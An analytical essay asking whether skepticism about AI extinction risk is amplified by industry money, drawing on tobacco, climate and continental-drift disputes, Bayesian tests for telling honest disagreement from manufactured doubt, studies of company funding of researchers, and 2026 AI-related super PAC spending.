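The first row, the widely quoted figure that contrarians appear in 49 percent more articles, is the least informative. The contrarians included politicians and business people, and many of their names came from a website that profiles people who spread climate disinformation, so they were likely to be well known already. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling acknowledged in their *Addendum* (2020) that simply showing these contrarians were more visible would be tautological. The count also included every mention of a name, so an article debunking a contrarian counted as much as one praising him.

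The gap disappears in mainstream outlets and reverses among published researchers. Still, surveys suggest that only a few percent of climate scientists reject the consensus, so near-equal mainstream coverage gives that view far more attention than its support among experts warrants. The study doesn't show who, if anyone, arranged this coverage.

### What carries over to AI

The selective-sharing model doesn't fit AI extinction well. Nobody can run repeated trials of whether humanity survives superintelligence, so there are no studies with misleading chance results to select. Narrower questions about present AI models do have repeated trials, such as tests of how often a model disobeys an instruction. A company could publicize only the reassuring runs, or a campaigner only the alarming ones.

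On extinction itself, a sponsor can only select people and arguments, so industrial selection is the closer comparison. With company money, a researcher who had always doubted superintelligence would publish more, train more students and get more calls from reporters. But in the case of the heart drugs, a trial eventually counted deaths, and researchers on both sides could see the result. No trial can settle in advance whether AI will cause extinction, so this kind of bias could last much longer.

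If ten researchers give the same explanation of why engineers will keep AI under control, a listener has also heard only one argument, endorsed ten times, and should be persuaded much less than by ten independent experiments. But the listener may count the argument ten times, as the model's policymakers did with repeated results. To correct for this, the listener would need to know what share of informed people accept the argument and what the others say against it. Readers need the same information to judge news coverage. Giving both sides equal time distorted climate reporting because it did not reflect the scientific consensus. On AI, a panel with one skeptic and one concerned researcher might over-represent either view.

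These mechanisms can amplify fear as easily as doubt. If B in the worked example were no better than A, 38 percent of ten-trial studies would still show six or more successes, which would give someone promoting B enough studies to cite. The sugar industry amplified both doubt and fear at once. In the 1960s, an industry foundation paid Harvard doctors for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and stressed the dangers of fat, according to O'Connor and Weatherall's *How powerful interests use science to sway public opinion* (2019).

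A donor who fears extinction from AI can fund researchers who already share that fear, or pay for journalism about it. If a public agency then funded the most productive researchers, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, it would further boost whichever side had found a sponsor first.

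## What evidence would tell honest dispute from amplified doubt?

Several scholars have drawn up checklists for telling a real scientific controversy from a staged one. Martin Weinel's *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (2008) sets out four criteria: the claim must connect with existing science, the person who started the controversy must have relevant expertise, there must be research behind the claim, and experts must still be arguing about it. Weinel calls a controversy counterfeit if it fails any one of these, and thinks policymakers should ignore it. Martini and Andreoletti's *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies* (2021) sets out six criteria and tests them on the dispute over statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs.

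The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, tells laypeople to check whether speakers are experts, are honest and answer criticism responsibly, and whether trustworthy experts agree. She thinks this is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and web access, but her example was climate change, on which experts already agreed.

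In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual criteria for spotting bad dissent are flawed. Using such criteria as a pass-or-fail checklist is risky because it can misjudge both honest scientists and dishonest companies. It is safer to treat each criterion as a source of evidence and weigh how strong that evidence is.

### When a fact counts as evidence

A fact favors one explanation over another only if it is likelier under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule works here just as it did for the ten-trial studies:

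new odds of amplified doubt = old odds × (chance of the fact if the doubt is amplified ÷ chance of the fact if the dispute is honest)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if companies are amplifying doubt, divided by its probability if the dispute is honest. Suppose we learn that a prominent skeptic works for an AI company. As an invented example, say the probability of this is 0.8 if companies are amplifying doubt and 0.6 if the dispute is honest, which is high because AI companies employ so many of the people who know the subject. The ratio is about 1.3, so someone who started out 50 percent confident that companies are amplifying doubt should move to 57 percent.

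Suppose internal documents come to light that contradict a company's public line. Using invented numbers again, suppose the chance of this is 0.3 if the doubt is amplified and 0.01 if the dispute is honest. The ratio is 30, which would raise the same person's belief that the doubt is amplified from 50 percent to 97 percent. The documents are strong evidence because they are much less likely to surface if the dispute is honest, even though they probably wouldn't surface in either case. If honest companies wrote incriminating-looking memos often enough to raise the 0.01 to 0.1, the ratio would fall to 3.

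In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies, which makes such conclusions almost eight times as likely in a nonprofit study. But company studies were only about 1.5 times as likely as nonprofit ones to lack an unfavorable conclusion (95 percent against 62), so a single report without one is weak evidence about who paid for it.

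Weak facts can add up, but only if they are independent. Eight independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would together shift the odds about eightfold. But if a skeptic draws a salary from a company, owns its shares and speaks at its events, those facts mostly follow from her having one job, and we should count them as roughly one fact.

### A dispute that proved honest

The dispute over continental drift is a case of honest doubt to compare with the amplified doubt about tobacco. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, didn't believe him. They objected that no known force could push a continent through the ocean floor, and many thought animals and plants had crossed on land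 bridges that later sank. In the 1960s, measurements of magnetism in the seafloor showed that it was spreading from mid-ocean ridges. Within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

The geologists who doubted Wegener's theory of continental drift were as wrong as the scientists who doubted that smoking causes cancer, but no industry had encouraged the geologists' doubts. Useful tests should therefore distinguish honest dispute from amplified doubt without relying on who turned out to be right.

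| Test | Amplified doubt predicts | Honest dispute predicts | Tobacco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do private and public statements match? | Sponsors admit in private what they deny in public | They match, apart from tone | Strong sign of amplification: the 1969 memo, "zephyr" for cancer |
| Does the money depend on what people claim? | Sponsors pick projects and results that suit them | Sponsors would pay for either answer | Strong sign: lawyers chose the special projects |
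| Did the view come before the interest? | Often not | Usually | Misleading: Little's views came first |
| Does the view survive a change of employer? | Often not | Usually | Some sign: a former research chief turned on his company |
| Do disinterested experts share it? | Few do | Many do | Little sign in 1954, strong after 1964 |
| Does it respond to new evidence? | The objections change but the conclusion stays | Some people change their minds | Strong sign: decades of calls for more research |
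| Does its reach match its standing among experts? | It gets far more attention than support | The two are roughly in line | Strong sign by the 1960s: mass advertising and mailings |
| Is there an independent consensus to doubt? | Yes | Not yet, or doubters argue with it on the merits | Weak in 1954, strong after 1964 |

### Statements and money

A large gap between private and public statements is the strongest sign in the table because it has few innocent explanations. Small gaps can arise innocently in many ways. People write carelessly in private, and one marketing executive's memo may not show what the company's scientists believed. Honest experts also simplify for the public, or soften what they say to avoid causing panic.

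We can sometimes find such a gap without leaked papers. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children. Most of the children's parents linked the start of symptoms to the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The researchers wrote that they had not proved an association. Yet, as Weinel recounts, Wakefield used a press conference and a video to raise doubts about the vaccine's safety and to recommend separate injections. At the time, anyone could have compared the paper with the publicity.

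Funding is stronger evidence of amplified doubt when the sponsor would not have paid for the opposite conclusion. Oil companies employed many of the geologists who argued about continental drift, and in 1926 an association of petroleum geologists held a well-known symposium on it. But the companies had no reason to prefer the view that continents stay still, because they needed accurate geology to find oil. The symposium's organizer, an oil executive, supported Wegener's theory of drift. Tobacco lawyers, by contrast, picked research for its usefulness in court.

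This test can miss industrial selection. A company that funds only researchers who already agree with it never has to tell them what to conclude, so there may be no instructions to find. The test can also raise false alarms. A foundation that thinks a problem is important will fund people who think so too, and their conclusions will match its view even if it would have welcomed contrary findings.

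### What happens when interests change

If a scientist held a view ten years before receiving a sponsor's money, the money can't have created that view. But the sponsor may still be amplifying doubt by funding scientists whose existing views suit it. The tobacco companies presumably wanted Clarence Cook Little partly because he had long believed that heredity causes cancer.

Experts have interests other than money. Sandman's (2017) column on expert disagreement lists financial self-interest, ideology, peer pressure and consistency as biases that affect all experts. Consistency is a particular problem for this test, because a geologist who had taught for thirty years that continents don't move would have a reason to defend that view even if nobody had paid him to.

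A change of employer comes closer to an experiment, because the person stays the same while their financial interest changes. Jeffrey Wigand, formerly head of research at Brown & Williamson, said on national television in 1996 that the company's executives knew nicotine was addictive. His statement suggests some of the industry's apparent agreement depended on salaries. But the company had fired him, and a skeptical viewer could have attributed his account to a grudge. People who leave may also keep shares or sign agreements not to criticize their old firm.

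The order of events also matters. R. A. Winkle lost his contracts with the makers of heart drugs after noticing possible side effects. Someone who saw only that his funding and his views had changed at about the same time might have concluded that the loss of funding changed his views, when his views had led to the loss of funding. People also pick employers they agree with, so a view that survives a move between two like-minded organizations has hardly been tested.

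### What other experts think

If experts with nothing to gain share a doubt, it probably doesn't depend on a sponsor. Most of the geologists who rejected continental drift had nothing to gain by doing so. Some reviewers without tobacco ties also found passive smoking harmless, which suggests some honest doubt, though far less than the industry's reviewers expressed.

The number of experts on each side can mislead, however. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of ten thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his word. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she agrees with him 90 percent of the time when he is right. If she also agrees 90 percent of the time when he is wrong,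 her agreement adds no evidence. If she agrees only 45 percent of the time when he is wrong, because she checks his reasoning, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right. Goldman thinks this is why creationists wouldn't deserve more trust than evolutionary biologists even if there were more of them.

Disinterested experts are also hard to find. Goldman points out that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to win funding. People outside the field don't share that interest, but they know less. A partial solution is to look for experts who speak against their own interests. Sandman similarly recommends that anyone trying to persuade skeptics choose an expert who leans the other way.

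### New evidence and old predictions

Most doubters of continental drift changed their minds when the seafloor measurements arrived. Tobacco companies kept saying that the harm from smoking was an open question, even as the evidence accumulated for decades. This difference is much easier to see in groups than in individuals. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, for example, rejected continental drift until he died in 1989, but that doesn't mean he was dishonest.

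Anderson suggests that laypeople can tell when someone has failed to respond to an argument, even if they don't understand the subject. In her example, an evolution denier claims that no fossils show one species changing into another. A paleontologist answers with a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier then repeats the claim word for word, without addressing the fossils.

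The tobacco companies would have passed that test easily, since their scientists always had a new objection. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, examine the proposal that dissent is appropriate only if dissenters respond to criticism of their views and share some standards for judging theories. They conclude that neither condition works. Refusing to change one's mind can also be reasonable if the new evidence is weak. It therefore helps to ask people in advance what evidence would change their minds, and then to check whether they do change them if that evidence appears.

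Goldman thinks that experts' past predictions may be a layperson's best guide to whom to trust. In 2000, only an expert could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust. Predictions about extinction are much harder to use this way. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check, and both a complete skeptic and someone who puts the risk at 10 percent this century would expect another year to pass safely. Shorter-range predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check, but someone can be good at those and still be wrong about extinction.

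### Reach, standing and consensus

To judge whether a view gets too much attention, we need to estimate its standing. Anderson offers a ladder of expertise that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to researchers active in the field and finally to its leaders and prizewinners. This helps us decide how seriously to take a former weapons physicist's opinions about cancer. It doesn't help us decide whether to believe Hinton or LeCun, because both are on the top rung.

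Excess reach doesn't prove there is a sponsor, either. In October 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, told the upper house of parliament that the HIV drug AZT was dangerously toxic, and urged members to read about it on the internet. Trials had shown that the drug cut HIV transmission from mothers to babies by about half. According to Weinel, Mbeki had probably picked up his doubts from a lawyer's manuscript and from websites run by a small group of mavericks. The dispute went on until 2003, when the courts forced the government to provide the drug. Because he was president, Mbeki could give a fringe view enormous reach without a company's backing.

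Whether doubt counts as "manufactured" depends above all on whether there is a consensus to doubt. Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy over Uncertainty*, explains that scholars use the word once they have established that experts hardly disagree about the science. Doctors still disagreed to some extent when the tobacco companies published their "Frank Statement" in 1954. The same statement would have been much worse in 1970. Anderson likewise advises suspending judgment until trustworthy experts agree, then accepting what they say even if a few dissent.

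Outsiders can easily misjudge whether a consensus exists. In the early 1990s the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied the US Congress not to fund LIGO, a planned gravitational-wave detector that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He said that the much cheaper detectors he had invented were just as sensitive, and he had two published papers to show for it. A member of Congress looking for published replies would have found almost nothing before 1992. Weinel explains that other physicists had rejected Weber's claims at conferences in the 1980s and hadn't thought them worth refuting in print. The published refutation of 1992 was really meant for politicians. Weber was an expert who seems to have believed what he said, so this was a misleading controversy without any manufactured doubt. (LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015.)

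A consensus can also be wrong. By the 1940s most American geologists had stopped arguing about continental drift, and Wegener, who proposed it, wasn't a geologist. Under Weinel's rule, anyone who took the idea to a government in 1950 would arguably have been starting a counterfeit controversy. Weinel accepts that a counterfeit claim may turn out to be true and that new discoveries can reopen a closed question, but a government that followed his advice would have ignored a correct theory until magnetic measurements supported it.

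A company whose unpublished tests show that its product is dangerous can also manufacture doubt before any public consensus forms. In that case, comparing the company's private and public statements is the better test.

### Motives and arguments

Even if all eight tests point to amplification, the skeptics could still be right. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. The valid criticisms of the US Environmental Protection Agency's report on passive smoking would have been just as valid if a cigarette company had written them.

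Goldman's distinction between two ways of learning from an argument shows where motives do matter. Sometimes a listener can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion. Then it makes no difference who is speaking. More often the listener can't check, and has to infer from how the experts perform which of them knows more, for instance because one has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. That inference relies on the speaker, so the speaker's motives are relevant. (Goldman warns that polished debaters can seem better informed than they are.)

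A bad motive is thus a reason to give someone's unsupported word less weight and to check whether they are sharing information selectively, but it never justifies skipping an argument we can check.

### Testing both sides

Anyone who searches only one side for suspicious facts will almost certainly find some. Suppose that an honest person has a 30 percent chance of looking bad on any one of the eight tests, which is another invented number, and that the tests are independent. The chance of looking bad on at least one is

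1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

An investigator running these tests would find something against 94 percent of honest skeptics and the same share of honest concerned researchers, so results from one side alone are not enough. The investigator needs to check whether that side does worse than the other, or worse than people in disputes that we know were honest.

The same tests can also detect amplified fear. An executive who warned the public about extinction but told the board not to worry would be in much the same position as a tobacco executive who privately accepted the link with cancer while publicly denying it. The tests also work well on Wakefield, who spread alarm about a vaccine. His claims went far beyond his own paper, and journalists later found that he had taken money from lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's makers.

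Experts can oversell a consensus, too. AEI's *Manufacturing Consensus* argues that scientists damaged public trust in expertise by mischaracterizing what they knew about whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. AEI is a conservative think tank, and some of its readers already distrusted those experts, so there is reason to check its account against what the scientists were telling each other at the time, the same check that exposed the cigarette makers.

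## Do AI companies pay for research that plays down the risk?

In 2018, Baum found only faint hints of politicized skepticism about superintelligence. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and most of those he described had no apparent ties to industry. An earlier survey of 45 projects trying to build general AI, a possible step toward superintelligence, had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risks. The closest match to the tobacco pattern was skepticism from two executives, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. One commentator thought Zuckerberg wanted people to see software as friendly and tame, but Baum accepted that this might be conjecture.

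Companies generally pay for doubt only when regulation threatens their profits, and in 2018 it wasn't clear that general AI would make much money. Baum thought that if it did, its makers would be highly motivated to protect it from regulation. He also thought that doubt might work even better for AI companies than it had for cigarette makers, because the people who build AI are also the ones who understand it best, while the crop scientists who grew tobacco were not the leading experts on lung cancer.

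With Anthropic close to a stock market listing in September 2026, AI companies now have a lot of money to protect. If they are paying to spread doubt about the risk, the evidence might be in election spending, paid influencers, or academic research, which is where the cigarette makers began.

Baum also suspected some academics of protecting their field's reputation and funding, but he expected this motive to matter less while AI was booming. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes a similar case, in which senior researchers worried about how a paper on deliberately malicious AI would affect AI funding and contacted its authors. This could happen without any company's involvement. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very concerned about AI, also accuses skeptics in industry of a conflict of interest like that of tobacco and oil companies. But he lists this last among several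 causes of skepticism, after unfamiliarity with the arguments, and doesn't measure how much it matters.

### The Grey Hoodie study

People who make the tobacco comparison usually rely on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris recruited scientists to oppose rules on passive smoking. The Abdallas listed the 267 tenure-track computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then searched the professors' websites and published CVs for ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

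They counted ties in two ways. "Direct funding" means a professor had at some point won a grant or award from one of the companies. "Any tie" also includes company money for graduate or postdoctoral study, and any past job, consulting work or internship with one of the companies. "Ethics" faculty are those with at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Faculty and tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as share of known | Yes, as share of all |
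| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| AI, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| All, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| Ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The widely quoted 97 percent leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics professors because their websites didn't give enough information. Depending on those 16, the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent, which is still a lot, to 98 percent. It is probably below 97, because one line about a Google grant is enough to count a professor as a "yes", while a "no" requires a fairly complete CV.

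Many of these ties are weak. An internship ten years ago counts as much as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla has a tie by this measure because he once interned at Google, but he still wrote the paper. There is also little sign that the companies targeted ethics researchers in particular, because AI professors in general were just as likely to have direct funding (58 percent of those with known funding sources in both groups).

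The bigger problem for anyone using the study in the extinction debate is that the Abdallas recorded professors' ties to companies but not whether those with company money thought AI was safer than their colleagues did. Many AI ethics researchers doubt extinction risk but want stricter regulation, so even if company money did make their work friendlier to industry, that wouldn't show how it affected anyone's views on extinction.

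The Abdallas acknowledge some of these limits. They call the analogy with tobacco imperfect, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and partly because the harms are much harder to demonstrate than a smoker's death. They don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, since outsiders learned what the tobacco companies intended only through lawsuits. They also say they chose the comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see why funding was a problem. That may be a good way to reach a complacent audience, but it is also a reason to put more weight on the counts than on the comparison.

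One reported case comes closer to a company influencing researchers' conclusions. In leaked documents from 2020, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Sirota's *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* says Reuters found that Google had introduced a review of papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. This is good evidence that Google tried to shape what its own scientists published, but it doesn't show that Google did the same to outside academics or to papers about extinction.

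### How the comparison spread

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI and other large-scale dangers, helped make the study known. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, he called it one of the most depressing papers he had read in years. Tegmark argued that tobacco and oil companies had become powerful enough to capture the governments that were supposed to restrain them, and that technology companies had already started to do the same. He got the history slightly wrong when he said that the link between smoking and lung cancer was still "largely silenced" twenty years after a 1950s paper, since the US Surgeon General had endorsed it in 1964.

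In 2023 Tegmark passed the study to Sirota, a journalist, and compared the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which experts promote the benefits of a comet that is about to hit Earth. Sirota then wrote the article comparing technology firms with cigarette makers, which Jacobin also ran. Most of the tobacco argument is Sirota's own, and he links the professors' funding to neglect of catastrophic risk without evidence that the funding caused the neglect.

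*Smokescreen* (Hiscott 2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, repeats the 88 and 97 percent figures without saying that they exclude everyone whose funding was unknown. Tegmark, Sirota, Jacobin and Hiscott all rely on the same count at four universities, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond that count.

Hiscott's main argument, which doesn't depend on those figures, is that companies can exploit the demand for evidence because good evidence about AI is hard to get and they control much of it. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". She says AI companies do a large share of AI safety research but have become much more secretive about it since 2020, so outsiders can't tell what risks they may have found. This worry is reasonable,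 given that tobacco companies kept their own results secret. But AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, so their secrecy is weak evidence that they are hiding dangers.

### Later counts of company money

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, while public and nonprofit organizations funded 51 percent. The company share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

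These shares are much lower than the Abdallas' because the Abdallas counted any professor who had ever received a company grant, while a paper counts here only if its authors thank the company. Twelve percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. That may be because companies fund better researchers or can pay for more computing power.

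*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports conflicts of interest in a third of peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, but takes no position on whether they do any harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article that advised governments on AI policy because five of its seventeen authors hadn't disclosed their company affiliations. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article should have told policymakers about these ties, whatever they thought of its advice.

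The best evidence that company money is associated with a different kind of research comes from a neighboring field. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had a tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough that the journal's rules would call for disclosure, but a tie was apparent from the article itself in only 20 percent. Company ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies steered attention from their products to their users, but the researchers say they can't prove that this happened.

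They also checked how much funding the public record misses by comparing the CVs of a group of journal editors with published funding statements and companies' public lists of awards. The public sources included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If the public record is similarly incomplete for AI researchers, Gnewuch and Ruas could have missed a lot of company money.

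Company-linked research can also favor the company through technical choices that each look defensible. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares how strict Meta's researchers and their collaborators were in different studies. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 before calling a result significant. In a study of whether Facebook was good for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1. In a collaboration on the 2020 US election, people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6 percent less, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, so this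 isn't evidence of cheating, but the corrected result would have met the well-being study's threshold. A company testing its AI models for dangerous behavior could make similar choices.

### Has anyone found a funding effect on extinction?

No study appears to have compared what researchers with and without company funding conclude about extinction risk, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. None from 2025 or 2026 has turned up among research preprints, where one would probably appear first, though one may exist elsewhere.

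The closest substitute is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey in which AI researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median of 5 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction. People in industry were slightly more hopeful about the overall effects of human-level AI, giving a median of 12.75 percent to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10 percent among academics, but both groups gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad one.

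This is weak evidence against a large effect. The survey compares people by employer, and many academics have taken company money too. As a hypothetical example, if such money lowered a person's estimate from 10 percent to 5, and half of the academics had taken it, academics would average 7.5 percent and people in industry 5. The visible gap would then be half the real effect, and rounded answers could hide much of the gap that remained. We also can't tell from the survey whether companies give extra money or publicity to a few prominent skeptics, because a handful of people wouldn't shift a median.

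AI companies also don't all want the same conclusion, which makes the effect of their funding harder to measure. Every cigarette maker benefited from doubt about cancer, but Meta employed the skeptic Yann LeCun for years while the heads of three rival labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. If Meta's funding lowered researchers' risk estimates and Anthropic's raised them, a study that grouped both companies as "industry" could miss both effects. A good study would separate the companies, include philanthropic funders, and record what researchers thought about the risk before they received funding.

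Any test of whether funding shapes researchers' views would also need to account for how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Knowing less about the arguments may make people less worried, or worried people may read more about the risks. In either case, a researcher's skepticism may be more closely related to what she has read than to who funds her.

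### Companies also pay people who are worried

AI companies fund a lot of safety research and employ many concerned researchers, which is the obvious reply to the charge. Hiscott, who makes the tobacco comparison, concedes that some leading figures in AI highlight the dangers of what their companies are building. A cigarette company would be unlikely to keep a head of research who spoke as openly about the dangers of its product as Evan Hubinger did about superintelligence while working at Anthropic.

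So the charge that AI companies in general pay scientists to deny extinction risk doesn't fit the largest frontier labs. The same companies may behave differently when the alleged harm comes from products people already use. AlgorithmWatch reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a 2026 court case that there wasn't enough evidence to blame the companies' products for addiction.

But a company that pays for safety research could still be playing down the risk. Tobacco companies also funded plenty of good science, and cited it in court as proof that they had acted responsibly. An AI company could also favor researchers with some kinds of concern over others. Yampolskiy calls someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe an "AI safety skeptic". A company has good reason to hire people who think the problem is serious but solvable, and much less reason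 to pay for research on whether it is unsolvable. There is no direct evidence that companies choose researchers on this basis. If they did, the resulting research could make the danger look more manageable than it is, even if everyone they hired was sincerely worried about extinction.

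## Who pays for the public campaign against AI risk warnings?

Companies that want to avoid regulation can try to influence elections as well as scientists. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, Americans have been able to run super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. People and companies in the AI business put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs before the November 2026 midterms.

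That money could pay for opposition to regulation, for attacks on the motives of people who warn about AI, or for publicity for scientists who doubt the risk. Only the last would closely match what the cigarette makers did.

### The donors

The biggest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the network. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz also owns a large stake in OpenAI, although the AI companies stress that they are independent of the political groups.

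The headline sums are partly pledges. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, which collects US campaign finance records (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, which would account for nearly all of the $50.3 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave more in 2026.

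Some of these donors' other political giving may have little to do with AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their total political giving for the election cycle at $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, mostly to help Republicans.

Meta started its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that another group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans with the approval of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI. The group has not disclosed its donors, so we can't tell how much of its money comes from AI companies.

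The opposing network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. It was founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic had given it $20 million by June 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Millions more came from undisclosed donors. Smaller committees such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also spent money against the industry's candidates or in favor of regulation.

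There is no single industry campaign. One frontier lab is the largest known donor to the side that wants more rules, while the president of another lab was among the largest donors to the side that wants fewer.

### What the ads said

Few viewers would have connected most of these ads with AI. Reporters at the Los Angeles Times found the scripts on both sides very generic. One ad quoted Trump saying that Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, "will never let you down". Leading the Future's first ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised him for promoting "American technology investment" and never mentioned AI directly.

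Ads that don't mention AI can't make voters doubt that it is dangerous, but politicians who see them know who paid for them. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after the Leading the Future network spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If she is right, the money could delay regulation without changing anyone's mind about the risk.

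The network's first negative ad did discuss AI. It attacked Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill required large AI companies to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents, and make sure their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the ad accused Bores of handing AI to "dysfunctional bureaucrats", which would "crush innovation", cost jobs and "fail to keep people safe".

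These arguments are about whether a law would work and what it would cost. Someone who feared extinction could also think the law was badly designed, so the ad is good evidence that its backers oppose regulation but little evidence that they are trying to deny the danger.

Leading the Future (2025) says that it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". A company could reasonably prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones. But Hashim and Irwin report that the network backed overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them. Under that policy, companies would face fewer rules until Congress agreed on new ones.

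### Attacks on motives

The ad against Bores also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder, were backing him. Popular Information calls this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. Josh Vlasto, the network's spokesman, described Bores as a tool of the effective altruism movement in an interview for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Bores answered that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

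In October 2025, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already separately suggested that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted such attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, all of which became much more common right after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law could do the job of regulation.

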